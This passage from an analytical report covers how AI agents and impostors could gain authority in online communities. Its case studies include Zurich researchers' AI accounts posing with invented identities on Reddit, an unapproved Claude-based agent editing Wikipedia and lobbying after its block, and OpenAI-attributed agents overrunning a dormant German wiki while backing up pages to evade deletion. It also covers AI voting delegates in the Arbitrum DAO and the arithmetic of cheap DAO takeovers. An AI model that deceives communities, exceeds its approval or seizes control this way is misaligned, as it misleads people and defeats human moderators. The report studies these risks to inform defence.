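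Some of the accounts were noticed, although the draft claims that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. MacGregor, still an ordinary member at the time, told Community Signal that he had come across one of the accounts in discussions he was part of. He first suspected a foreign misinformation campaign, then decided that the account was a bot. He did not report it, and later felt bad about that. Reddit had also removed apparently more than half of the accounts during the experiment for violating its terms of service, although its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment. But losing 20 accounts may not matter much to an operator who wants a trusted account if a dozen survive.

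Winning arguments is also a different skill from running a forum. Jaidka and Ahmed classified 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. About 43% claimed a personal identity or background, such as being a lawyer or a veteran, and about 65% appealed to first-hand experience. Only two appealed to the forum's own norms or procedures. Someone hoping to become a moderator would normally show interest in the rules, but these accounts had no reason to. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written comments can earn a community's marks of respect, but not whether an agent could convince moderators that it would make a good colleague.

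The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. The moderators filed an ethics complaint asking for an apology, a review of how the university had approved the study, and a recommendation against publishing it. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators announced the experiment to their members and named the 13 active accounts. The announcement is preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The moderators locked the accounts' comments but left them up so that members could read them. Reddit then banned all the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

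None of the accounts is known to have held or requested a moderator role, so the moderators had none to take back. The deltas were harder to undo than a role would have been, because they recorded real changes of mind, some of them in response to invented life stories.

### Eostrix: a near-unanimous vote for a banned user

A human came much closer to gaining authority under a false identity. In October 2021 an account named Eostrix stood for administrator of the English Wikipedia. The nomination, in *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), praised the account's 22,000 edits over two years, which included article writing and behind-the-scenes work. The count stood at 123 in favour, one against and two neutral when the candidacy ended abruptly on 20 October.

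Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors that deals with the most serious disputes, blocked the account Eostrix after concluding that it was a second account of Icewhiz, a banned editor. *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) quotes committee member Beeblebrox, who called the episode a "very determined, carefully planned attempt to fool the community". Beeblebrox thought the attempt would probably have worked if one colleague had not pursued the matter for quite some time.

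Little of the evidence is public, and the committee's decision was not unanimous. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny the allegation. Someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it on a website for discussing Wikipedia, and members there replied that both accounts made the rare mistake of writing "all be it" for "albeit". Few editors questioned the block.

The voters were probably right about the work they examined but wrong about the person behind it. More than 120 people had a chance to look at the edits, and some presumably looked carefully, but nothing in the edits revealed the mistake, because someone can compile a good record whoever they are. Reviewers of Jia Tan's early patches faced the same limit.

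Readers of the article argued about how much effort the deception had taken. One estimated more than 700 hours, assuming two minutes for each of the 22,000 edits. Another replied that the account had made only about 8,500 edits to articles, and that 84% of those were automated. The remaining 1,400 or so would have taken about 48 hours at the same speed. Both figures are guesses, and the lower one excludes all the work outside articles. But if most of the article edits were automated, much of what impressed the voters was work that software already does well. An agent could do the rest too, but it would still need two years to build as long a record.

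The committee identified Eostrix by comparing the account with an earlier, banned user whose habits editors knew well. That comparison would not be possible for a new AI agent unless its operator had already lost similar accounts. After the block, several editors suggested automatically checking all candidates for second accounts, using the technical data that Wikipedia holds on its users. Others objected on privacy grounds, and later argued that the data would not have exposed Eostrix.

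The Eostrix case is a limited guide to what would happen with an AI candidate. Voters in 2021 had no reason to ask whether a candidate was an AI, and today some certainly would ask. Eostrix also never got an administrator's powers, so nobody knows whether the person behind the account would have abused them or just kept tidying articles.

### The agent that complained about its block

The best-documented agent to edit Wikipedia lasted a much shorter time. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account of that name began editing in the first week of March 2026, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including one on Long Bets, which The Wikipedian considered competent enough to pass a casual review. The volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it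 was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, the program that also ran MJ Rathbun.

An editor blocked the agent for running as an unapproved bot, two weeks before Wikipedia adopted its stricter rule against AI-written articles. The agent could still write on its own talk page, where editors leave messages for an account. When the same editor later asked about its purpose, it answered at length and named its alleged operator. Another editor posted a string of text meant to make Claude-based agents stop working. The agent responded by complaining, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It said the block kept it from the noticeboard for such complaints and asked any uninvolved editor to file one on its behalf. It then lost access to the talk page.

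The agent continued the argument on a blog, where it called the block fair but objected to being interrogated afterward about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its articles. "I chose them," it wrote, in a passage quoted by 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

It is unclear how much of this was the agent's own idea. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he set it to work because he thought important material was missing from Wikipedia. The agent said it picked the articles and made the edits without his approval. Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the blog posts may have been his idea, but there is no similar admission about the complaint on the talk page. None of the reports describes the agent asking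 to be more than an ordinary editor.

Unlike the Zurich comments, the complaint shows the kind of procedural knowledge that Wikipedia expects from its administrators. Within days of its first dispute, the agent had found the relevant rules and the right noticeboard, and had worked out that it needed somebody else to file for it. But it used this knowledge badly, in a quarrel with the people whose goodwill it needed, and a candidate for administrator who did the same would quickly lose votes.

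On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It went quiet without arguing in public, and an editor blocked it. By then an editors' discussion about protecting against agents had drawn more than 140 comments. One participant was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that edited Wikipedia undetected. Both known cases came to light because editors noticed them, so they can't show whether that participant was right. An agent that wrote less recognisably, kept to small corrections and never blogged would be following roughly the same path as Eostrix.

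### DseWiki: occupying a site without a role

In early summer 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The wiki was about 25 years old and had received only around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents had timed tasks that involved finding information on the web, and they used the wiki as a message board to exchange answers and tips.

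According to Willison's timeline, agents posted test links on a practice page of another wiki, UseModWiki, on 11 May. They began leaving collections of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed and started cleaning up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

The moderator deleted the pages by hand, one at a time. Business Today (2026) reports that this took at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks, and tens of hours in total. Around the peak, the moderator was removing about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400. The agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies of pages they expected to lose. The clean-up continued for five weeks after the main wave of edits had ended.

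Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by agents. About 98.5% of the edits they identified came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. This is weak evidence by itself that the agents were OpenAI's, because many other companies use the same service. But OpenAI treated the agents as its own in its response, which included a promise to monitor its models more closely. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had been on the site for roughly two months.

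The agents did not hold authority on DseWiki in the sense that matters for a moderator or administrator. Anyone could create a page there, so the agents' thousands of edits gave them no right that other visitors lacked. They could not ban the moderator or lock a page against deletion, and nobody had appointed them or agreed to be bound by what they wrote. The reports do not mention any attempt to obtain a role. Their operator had set the tasks, and the wiki was useful for completing them.

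For about a week, the agents had practical control of DseWiki. They decided most of what was new on the site because they could write pages faster than one person could delete them. The moderator had all the formal authority but too little time to use it effectively. This was another case of agents gaining authority by default, but they got only halfway, because DseWiki had no adoption rule like the Arch User Repository's and still had a moderator who cared enough to spend the evenings deleting pages.

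A community can dismiss a bad moderator, but the agents on DseWiki had no position to lose. Deleting pages did not make them leave, and Willison presumes that the edits stopped because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI ended the occupation, and the wiki's own moderator had no say in the decision.

Within hours of the first report, volunteers began finding sites other than DseWiki where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Larger institutions have had trouble too. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking service and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that the Foundation, not OpenAI, discovered and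 reported the activity.

AI agents that already occupy a forum or wiki could gain authority over it if the people running it took activity as a sign of commitment. The host of a neglected wiki, for example, might want to hand it to whoever used it most. On DseWiki in June 2026, the agents would have ranked far ahead of the moderator by number of edits. The moderator mainly removed content.

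## Voting with delegated tokens: the Arbitrum case and other AI delegates

A DAO can delegate an exact amount of voting power and check afterwards how the delegate voted, whereas a wiki either makes an account an administrator or doesn't. In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO delegated the voting power of 7,000,000 ARB to Event Horizon's pool. About six months later, after very few small holders had taken part, the pool handed its voting to AI agents.

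### A pool with few voters

Someone with $500 worth of ARB has little reason to vote, because the result will almost never depend on them. Event Horizon wanted to let such people steer a much larger block of votes. Anyone could get a free, non-transferable "Voter Pass", even without owning ARB, after the service Gitcoin Passport checked for signs that their account belonged to a distinct person. As the team described the system to Arbitrum DAO in April 2024, the pool would copy each Arbitrum proposal to its own site, hold a vote among pass holders, and close that vote 24 hours before the DAO's. It would then cast the whole block for the winning side, however few pass holders had voted. Event Horizon called this "implicit delegation". It expected low turnout to correct itself, since each vote counts for more when fewer people vote.

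In a preliminary vote that month, 132.02 million ARB supported the loan and about 361,000 opposed it. Later discussion in the Arbitrum forum thread *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* was less one-sided. One delegate argued that token holders have a reason to vote carefully, because a bad decision lowers the value of their tokens, and that pool members would lack this incentive. Event Horizon replied that existing delegates also vote with other people's tokens. The same delegate thought that a veto over the pool would limit it to decisions that established delegates liked. SEEDGov, a delegate that voted in favour, called the loan a "controlled experiment". The loaned tokens came to only about 7% of a quorum. The DAO's Multisig Support Service (MSS), which looked after its shared wallets, was to hold the veto in place of the original committee.

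Event Horizon (2024) reported that average turnout rose from about seven voters before the loan to 15.2 over five proposals in October 2024, and to around 18 in December. By then it had issued 610 passes, so about 3% of pass holders were voting. The team's mid-term report put the usual turnout for the first six months at 10 to 15 voters, compared with the few thousand the team had expected.

With 15 voters, a majority of eight accounts could direct 7,000,000 votes, or 875,000 each, without their owners holding any ARB. One vote in December 2024 came close to this. It concerned OpCo, a proposed company that would carry out the DAO's plans, with 22 million ARB set aside for it. The record posted by hvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] OpCo* shows 13 voters, with eight for, four against and one abstaining. If three of the eight had switched sides, the pool would have opposed OpCo. Event Horizon's own list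 of results records the pool as voting against OpCo, apparently in a separate round, so a few people may well have changed the pool's position.

Delegates held about 320 million ARB of votes in March 2025, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, so the pool's 7 million was 2.2% of the total. Its share of the votes cast was larger when turnout was low, and would have been 3.5% in a vote that drew 200 million ARB. By switching sides, it could change the margin by 14 million. The loan proposal had called a rogue vote "virtually impossible" because the pool could not pass anything without broad support from others. The pool did need that support, but it could still decide a vote in which other voters were closely split.

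### Handing the votes to agents

Event Horizon first mentioned voting agents in December 2024, when it suggested that 500 bots following their owners' wishes might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand. After several dozen calls with users, the team concluded that extra voting power had not been enough. The team said users wanted to be heard but did not want to "do governance". A conscientious voter still had to read long forum threads, join calls, vote in a preliminary round and again on the blockchain, and perhaps explain both votes.

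In the new system, a user spent under two minutes answering questions about their priorities. An agent then read each proposal, voted, and recorded its reasons. It soon began reading the forum discussion too. Users could preview the vote and overrule it. Event Horizon compared the user to an emperor and the agent to a consul who represents the emperor's interests until told otherwise. It wanted each agent to represent one person or organisation, and said it did not want thousands of agents acting on their own behalf. The old voting buttons were being phased out, so users who wanted to decide for themselves would tell the agent how to vote.

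The number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks. Event Horizon calculated that each represented about 43,000 ARB, enough to rank around 65th among the DAO's voters. The report presented this as proof that effort had been the overlooked half of the problem.

The two turnout figures measure different things, though. The 10 to 15 were people who came back for each proposal, while the 150 were agents, which keep voting after their owners forget about them. A person who answered the questions once in spring and never returned would count as a voter on every later proposal.

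The operator also had a lot of control, since it wrote the software, chose what the agents read and decided which votes to open. In the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates*, a delegate noticed that an election for OpCo's oversight committee was missing from the pool's site, and asked whether the team had decided not to use the 7 million votes in it, and by what criteria. Such a decision could matter more than anything an individual agent did.

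The pool was hard to check even though its agents gave reasons for their votes. On one grants programme, Event Horizon reported 79 votes in favour and 17 against, with a summary of the arguments. The summary ends by praising a "sustainable support network", which fits a proposal for peer support groups on the same list much better than a grants programme. It also mentions a handful of "forced votes", cast on outside instruction. These may be users overruling their agents, but a reader could not tell. Another report presented a debate between two characters, Alice and Bob, about lowering the DAO's quorum, and scored how strongly each side felt. The supporters' score rose from 85 to 90 out of 100 and the opponents' from 60 to 80, but Event Horizon did not explain how it measured this.

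### The Sybil attack inside the pool

Shortly before the agents took over, somebody used multiple accounts to influence a pool vote. About 30 accounts voted that day, roughly twice the usual number. Event Horizon suspected a troll from the delegates' own circle. The team blamed the Gitcoin check, which it had set too low.

The team argued that agent voting would make a repeat harder. Because every vote would pass through an agent it ran, the team could freeze a suspicious group and look for accounts that gave their agents similar instructions. It would also track internet addresses, block services that hide them, and give the MSS 22 hours after each pool vote to step in. The team admitted that this centralised the pool, but defended it on the grounds that members had paid nothing for their votes, and called voting there "a free privilege and not a right".

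It also argued that as more agents joined and kept voting, an attacker would need more fake accounts to outvote them. If 150 genuine agents all agreed, an attacker would need 151. But genuine agents will sometimes disagree, and if they split 90 to 60, an attacker who joins the smaller side needs only 31. The two-minute setup that brought in real users would also make fake accounts easier to create, at least until the other checks caught them. Comparing instructions is a weaker check than it sounds, because a language model can easily write 31 different sets.

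The growth also raised a new question, which was who controlled the agents. SEEDGov asked this after pointing out that barely 18 people had voted in December, while the pool now had 187 active agents. The agents might have belonged to 187 people who found them more convenient, but the number of agents alone could not confirm this.

Event Horizon also offered to have the pool abstain from any contentious vote it was likely to decide. This would have removed most of the danger, but it would also have defeated most of the pool's purpose, which was to give small holders a say, because they would have had one only when it made no difference to the outcome. The pool's votes would still have helped proposals reach quorum.

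### How the DAO took most of the votes back

L2BEAT, an Arbitrum delegate that researches Ethereum networks, had voted for the loan in 2024. In May 2025 it asked the DAO to decide what to do about the change. The pool was then the 19th largest delegate, and almost all its votes came from the treasury. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* called agent voting a good approach but said it was outside the original proposal. It gave the DAO the options of leaving the 7,000,000 ARB in place, reducing it to 100,000, or taking it all back. Either of the first two would acknowledge the change, and reducing the amount would let the experiment continue with too few tokens to swing a vote.

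Event Horizon supported the proposal. It had earlier argued that its mandate was to raise participation, that agents did this, and that people could still vote by instructing them. Most delegates who explained their votes disagreed about the mandate. They had lent the votes to bring in more people, and thought that a switch to AI needed new consent. One delegate, who wanted to take back all the votes, complained that L2BEAT should not have had to hold the team to account. Another feared setting a precedent for projects to win votes for one purpose and use them for another.

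GFX Labs (2025) noted that the pool had not brought in small users as promised, and considered 7 million votes too many for a speculative use. It added that the DAO could lend more if the agents proved useful. Another delegate in the same forum discussion wanted a public voting record and an explanation of how the agents decided, but acknowledged that the pool had done no harm in nearly a year.

The most practical argument for leaving the votes alone was that the DAO was struggling to reach quorum on changes to Arbitrum's constitution, which needed 5% of all votable tokens, about 215 million ARB, to take part. A pending proposal, recorded by hvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] AIP*, would lower the requirement to 4.5%, or about 190 million. A delegate called JoJo pointed out that removing 7 million reliable votes would offset more than a quarter of that reduction. Entropy, another participant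 in the DAO's governance, supported removing the votes but abstained because it wanted to wait a week, until the quorum vote was safer.

JoJo later decided that the two questions should stay separate. If a DAO leaves a large block of tokens with an unsuitable delegate because it needs the turnout, that delegate becomes hard to remove for a reason unrelated to how it votes. Several delegates suggested lending the returned tokens to people with good attendance records instead.

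The vote closed on 5 June 2025. L2BEAT's *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records these totals:

| Option | ARB | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 7,000,000 | 1.0 million | 0.5% |
| Reduce to 100,000 | 139.1 million | 69.8% |
| Take everything back | 15.8 million | 7.9% |
| Abstain | 43.5 million | 21.8% |

Excluding abstentions, 89% voted for the reduction. The MSS then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in the discussion of L2BEAT's proposal. A few delegates wished there had been an option between 100,000 and 7 million ARB.

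The pool also voted on the proposal, with 189 agents backing the reduction, 25 voting to keep the loan, three voting to end it and one abstaining. The result says little about whether agents would willingly give up 98.6% of their power, because Event Horizon had already endorsed the cut in a discussion its agents could read, and users could tell their agents what to do. Divided among 218 agents, the cut from 7 million votes to 100,000 reduced each agent's share from about 32,000 to about 460, which was below the 1,000 ARB that Event Horizon had set in its mid-term report as the minimum for a meaningful vote.

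The forum and the vote record show that the DAO took back nearly all the votes about three months early. A later account by Shreves, *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, makes the DAO look more passive by saying it let the loan expire after a year. Event Horizon reported over $204 million in votes in October 2024, before it had any voting agents, as a running total across proposals in several DAOs. Shreves attributes that figure to more than 200 AI agents. The pool remained active after September 2025. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows 385 votes in an internal poll that ended on 3 December, but the poll does not establish how many ARB the pool could still vote with.

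### The case for 1,000 imperfect agents

Event Horizon's best argument was that 1,000 agents, each matching its user's wishes 95% of the time, represent people better than ten humans who vote exactly as they want. The team saw no special value in having a human cast the vote. These agents can fairly be compared with ordinary delegation, where a token holder who picks a well-known delegate usually gives no instructions on particular votes and may disagree with many of the delegate's choices. An agent that knows even a little about its user's priorities could represent that user better.

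The arithmetic also works if one accepts the assumptions. Suppose 60% of 1,000 users favour a proposal. If ten of them were chosen at random to vote, a majority would support it about 63% of the time, they would tie about 20% of the time, and a majority would vote against it about 17% of the time. If all 1,000 users instead had agents that each voted as their user would 95% of the time, 570 of the 600 supporters' agents would be expected to vote in favour, as would 20 of the 400 opponents' agents by mistake. The total of 590 is close to the true 600, and chance errors would almost never turn it into a minority.

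Event Horizon did not measure the 95% figure, however, and its mid-term report made the same argument with 10,000 agents at 90%. The team proposed to ask users after a vote whether they agreed with their agents' choices, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Continued use is weak evidence because the product is aimed at people who don't want to follow governance, and they may keep using an agent without checking how it voted. The team could have measured agreement by asking a sample of users to vote before seeing their agents' choices, and then comparing the votes.

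The calculation also assumes that agents make their mistakes independently. Agents running on one model, with the same forum discussion to read, would probably make some of the same mistakes. A misleading summary in a proposal could catch all of them at once. The effect is easiest to see when opinion is closer, with 520 users in favour and 480 against:

| How the agents' mistakes fall | For | Against |
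|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 520 | 480 |
| 5% on each side, independently (expected result) | 518 | 482 |
| 5% of all agents, every one a supporter's | 470 | 530 |

The agents are 95% accurate in both of the last two rows, but the wrong side wins in the last one. Average accuracy can also hide errors that all the agents share. If they are all right on 19 proposals and all wrong on the twentieth, they are still 95% accurate, but adding 10,000 more like them would not help on the twentieth.

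Under a standard statistical formula, if *n* agents' errors have a correlation of *r*, they cancel out only as well as those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent agents. For 1,000 agents and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. The 1,000 agents would still draw on many more people's preferences than ten human voters could, but they would lose most of the protection against error that their number seems to provide.

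The pool's records give little evidence of how similar its agents were. The 13 people who voted on OpCo split eight to four. Later, the agents supported the quorum reduction by 199 to 20 and their own loss of votes by 189 to 25. These margins could reflect shared reasoning, but human delegates also favoured the agents' loss of votes by a wide margin. In the December 2025 poll, an election with six candidates, the pool's votes were much more spread out, and the winner got under 40%.

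Shared weaknesses would matter most if somebody tried to exploit them. JoJo thought agents were too easy to fool. An attacker who wants to mislead 150 human voters has to find something that works on most of them, but if the voters are 150 agents built alike, the attacker can privately test a proposal's wording on a copy of the model until it gives the desired vote.

It is also unclear what the agent is supposed to match. Someone who ticked "decentralisation" and "revenue" in a two-minute questionnaire may have no opinion on how a treasury programme should pay its managers, but the agent will still produce a vote and a reason. People who do have opinions sometimes revise them. JoJo first intended to leave the pool's 7 million votes alone, but voted for the cut after several days of talking to other delegates. An agent following that first position would have voted the other way, unless it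 could take part in those conversations and predict which arguments would persuade its user.

### Plans for other AI delegates

After losing most of its votes, Event Horizon focused more on tools for human delegates. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a proposal it drew up with a working group, acknowledges that DAOs are far from running autonomously and collects delegates' product requests. The team had also been looking into a "delegate mode", in which an agent would vote with a delegate's existing tokens and write the explanations for those votes. This would need no loan from the treasury, but people who had delegated to a human might wonder whether they had agreed to let an agent vote for them.

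NEAR, another blockchain network, drew up a more ambitious plan to start with AI assistants, move on to AI delegates, and eventually have an AI chief executive. Shreves reports that the network's new governance system, House of Stake, went live in late 2025, funded by creating 0.5% more NEAR tokens a year. This gave NEAR a steady budget and a place to try the plan, but it did not put an AI delegate in charge of any votes or install an AI chief executive. Moving from assistants to delegates is a considerable step because a delegate's bad votes count, whereas people can ignore bad advice from an assistant.

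In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed that people have personal agents, trained on their own preferences, to vote for them. Event Horizon's system also uses one agent per person. But if each agent votes only with its owner's tokens, creating more agents brings no extra votes, which largely removes the Sybil problem. It also largely settles the dispute over whether the agent has a mandate, because the owner can authorise and dismiss it. If most people chose the same two or three models, their agents could still make the same errors, which could affect far more than 7 million votes.

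Some companies have built tools that advise voters without voting for them. One such company, x23.ai, summarised proposals and tracked delegates across 29 DAOs. It closed in September 2025 because its team wanted a business with healthier finances. Shreves thinks such tools are hard to sustain because everyone benefits from them but few DAOs want to pay. AI delegates have the same problem, and an operator could also run out of money while its agent still holds other people's votes.

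### Agreement with past votes

*DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past DAO proposals, so its votes had no effect. The AI received each proposal with material from the surrounding discussions and decided how to vote. The paper reports close agreement between the AI's choices and the DAOs' actual decisions.

This shows that an agent can read a proposal and reach a conclusion the DAO would find normal, which was not obvious a few years ago. However, a high rate of agreement with vote outcomes is easier to achieve than it seems. Unpopular proposals are often dropped during discussion or rejected in a preliminary vote, so those that reach a final vote tend to pass. If nine in ten pass, a program that always votes yes will match the outcome 90% of the time. An agent that has read the discussion may also have inferred from it how the vote would go. The more informative cases are the few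 proposals that failed and those on which the largest holders and the majority of voters disagreed.

Even perfect agreement with a DAO's past votes would not prove good judgement, because DAOs make mistakes. Arbitrum's DAO lent votes to Event Horizon in 2024 and took nearly all of them back nine months later, yet a test based on agreement would mark an agent wrong for opposing the loan. A better test would follow proposals after they passed and check whether the money achieved what its recipients had promised. This would take longer, and somebody would have to decide what counts as success. Arbitrum's delegates had the same problem with the loan, and one who voted to cut Event Horizon's pool of votes observed that the DAO had never set clear targets at the start.

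## Gaining control of a DAO through reputation, tokens or many accounts

The Arbitrum DAO could take back most of the votes it had lent because it still owned the tokens behind them. A DAO usually cannot take back votes that a member has earned or bought. How an agent might collect enough votes to control a DAO depends on what the DAO counts as a vote.

### Votes that members earn by working

Colony, a platform for running DAOs, gives influence to people who do paid work. According to Colony's *Reputation*, a member gains reputation mainly when the organisation pays them in its own token. Payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar or another currency, earns no reputation, so an organisation can hire someone without giving them a say. A worker on a funded task gets the money and the reputation only after someone approves the result. Members can't sell reputation or move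 it to another account. They need both reputation and tokens to vote or propose anything.

Reputation also decays, halving about every 3.5 months. A simple model shows what this does to a member's influence over time:

R(t+1) = (1 − d)R(t) + w

Here R(t) is the member's reputation in month t, d is the fraction that decays each month, and w is the points the member earns each month. Colony's half-life corresponds to a d of about 18%. Reputation stops growing at R = w/d, when the monthly loss, dR, equals the monthly gain, w. Because d is the same for everybody, it cancels out when members' totals are compared, so in the long run a member's share of the votes equals their share of newly rewarded work.

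Suppose ten people each earn 10 points a month and an agent earns 100. With 18% monthly decay, each person settles at about 56 points and the agent at about 556, which is half of the total. With 5% decay, the figures are 200 and 2,000, and the agent still has half. One more point would give the agent a majority, while an eleventh person earning at the same rate as the others would eventually give the people one.

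Decay does affect how quickly the agent approaches half the votes. If the ten people have already reached their steady level when the agent starts from zero, it has a third of the votes after 3.5 months, 43% after seven and nearly 48% after a year. Without decay, ten people with two years of work behind them would start with 2,400 points, and the agent would have only 25% after a year. Colony uses decay to reward recent contributions and to stop early members from keeping their influence forever, but decay also favours any newcomer who works fast. It reduces the influence of a member who stops working, so an agent with half the votes would have a third 3.5 months after its last payment.

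To earn 100 points a month, the agent must get ten times as much paid work approved as anyone else. This is the main obstacle, and its difficulty varies because each organisation decides what it pays for. Some may send newcomers a few tokens "just for asking nicely", according to Colony. Reputation also affects a member's ability to move funds, so an agent that already had a large share of it could support payments to itself, which would earn it more reputation.

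It is debatable whether an agent that gains half the votes this way has taken over the DAO. The system is meant to let the people who do the work decide, and the agent did half the work. But this principle makes most sense if work is a sign of commitment. A person who spends two years on a project has given up other things for it and will probably care what happens to it. An agent's output depends mostly on how much computing its operator pays for, so its votes would reflect the operator's budget, even though Colony designed the system as an alternative to rule by the wealthy.

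The operator could also make the agent harder to notice by dividing its work among ten accounts that earn 10 points each. The agent's total would be the same, but other members would see an organisation of 20 members with equal points.

### How many tokens a majority takes

In token voting, the number of tokens someone needs to control a DAO depends on who else votes. *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation* (Droll, Kaushik and Messias) cites earlier research that found about 15% of voting power is used. In a DAO with that turnout, a holder whose tokens are already part of that 15% needs just over 7.5% of all tokens to outvote the rest. Someone using tokens that have never voted needs more than 15% if every existing voter opposes them.

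Unanimous opposition is unusual. If existing voters split with 9% of all tokens on one side and 6% on the other, a newcomer who joins the smaller side can reverse the result with just over 3%. Even against unanimous opposition, buying tokens from regular voters brings the requirement back to 7.5%, because it also takes votes away from the opposition. All these figures are lower when turnout is lower. On average, less than 10% of tokens take part in votes at Uniswap and Compound, two large financial DAOs, according to Balietti and colleagues, so a regular voter there could need only about 5%.

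If nobody votes against a proposal, an attacker needs only enough tokens to meet the quorum. BonkDAO, which managed the treasury of a joke cryptocurrency, had a quorum of 1% of its tokens and no delay between passing a proposal and carrying it out. In July 2026 somebody spent about $4.4 million on enough tokens to reach that 1%, cast almost all the votes, and took about $20 million. The attacker had presented the proposal as a reward for people who voted yes, according to Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*.

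Ordinary turnout would probably have protected BonkDAO. If 15% of the tokens had voted against the proposal, the attacker would have needed about 15 times as many tokens as it used. These would have cost at least $66 million, more than three times what the treasury lost. This estimate is rough, because buying that many tokens would push up the price and the attacker could sell some of them afterwards.

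### Cheap takeovers in 2026

Blockaid, which sells protection against governance takeovers, counted at least seven between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with losses of about $22 million. The votes and payments are on public blockchains, where others can check them. The attacker who took over BarnBridge, an abandoned financial project, spent only about $600 on tokens. Sandmark's *BarnBridge Becomes Second Dormant-DAO Takeover in a Month, BlockSec Warns* (2026) explains that most holders had stopped participating, but the voting system still worked. About 50 users had given BarnBridge's contracts permission to move their money and never revoked that permission. Control of the DAO let the attacker use those permissions to take roughly $777,000.

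Other DAOs were almost as cheap to attack. An attacker bought control of two applications on Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode, according to Molly White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The companies that run the connected Cosmos Hub network halted it for about a day and recovered some of the tokens, but $1.8 million had already left. At the lending service Moonwell, an attacker spent about $1,800 on enough tokens to push a proposal past the quorum, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*.

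| DAO | Cost of the votes | What the votes put within reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | About $20 million, taken | 4.5 |
| Neutron applications | $20,200 | $9.5 million, of which $1.8 million was taken | 470 |
| Moonwell | About $1,800 | About $1 million, at risk | 560 |
| BarnBridge | About $600 | About $777,000, taken | 1,300 |

Some attackers borrow the money they need through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no security. In April 2022 an attacker used one to gain a brief majority in the Beanstalk DAO and took about $182 million. The method still worked in October 2026 against X100, a project run by a three-seat senate. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, reports that the attacker borrowed about $1.94 million, won two of the seats by a margin of roughly a millionth of a token, and passed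 a proposal that sold the treasury's tokens for almost nothing. The attacker made about $4.85 million. A day later somebody used 0.000055% of the voting power to take a key role at Yapeswap, a trading service with no quorum.

The takeover of Hifi Finance, a lending project, came to light the same week. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on a blockchain researcher known as Spreek, who linked a last-minute ballot to four transfers that had passed through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The vote gave the attacker control of the DAO. The attacker then created 25 million new governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral moved out.

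Voting late leaves opponents no time to gather votes, and the new tokens would have made the attacker hard to outvote afterwards. But this is one researcher's account, and it omits the attacker's original stake and how many people normally voted.

Nothing in it ties the takeover to an AI agent. A person or a simple script can wait for the end of a ballot. People have also long used several wallets to hide how much they are buying, so the four funding transfers don't point to an AI agent, though they might suggest several wallets. In 2024 a large investor known as Humpy built up a stake in Compound by using several wallets, then passed a proposal that sent some of the DAO's funds to a vault Humpy controlled.

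### How few voters decide

An attacker faces less opposition when a handful of holders already decide most votes. Balietti and colleagues cite research on 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. Droll and colleagues report that a few dozen voters hold decisive power in several DAOs, and that only about 1% of users vote frequently.

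Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) studied the voting power of insiders, such as a project's owners, administrators and developers, in 872 DAOs. In 7.54% of the DAOs, insiders had enough votes on average to control decisions. In 20.41%, they had decided at least one proposal by themselves. An agent that joined such a group, or took over a member's account, would start much closer to a majority than an outsider buying tokens.

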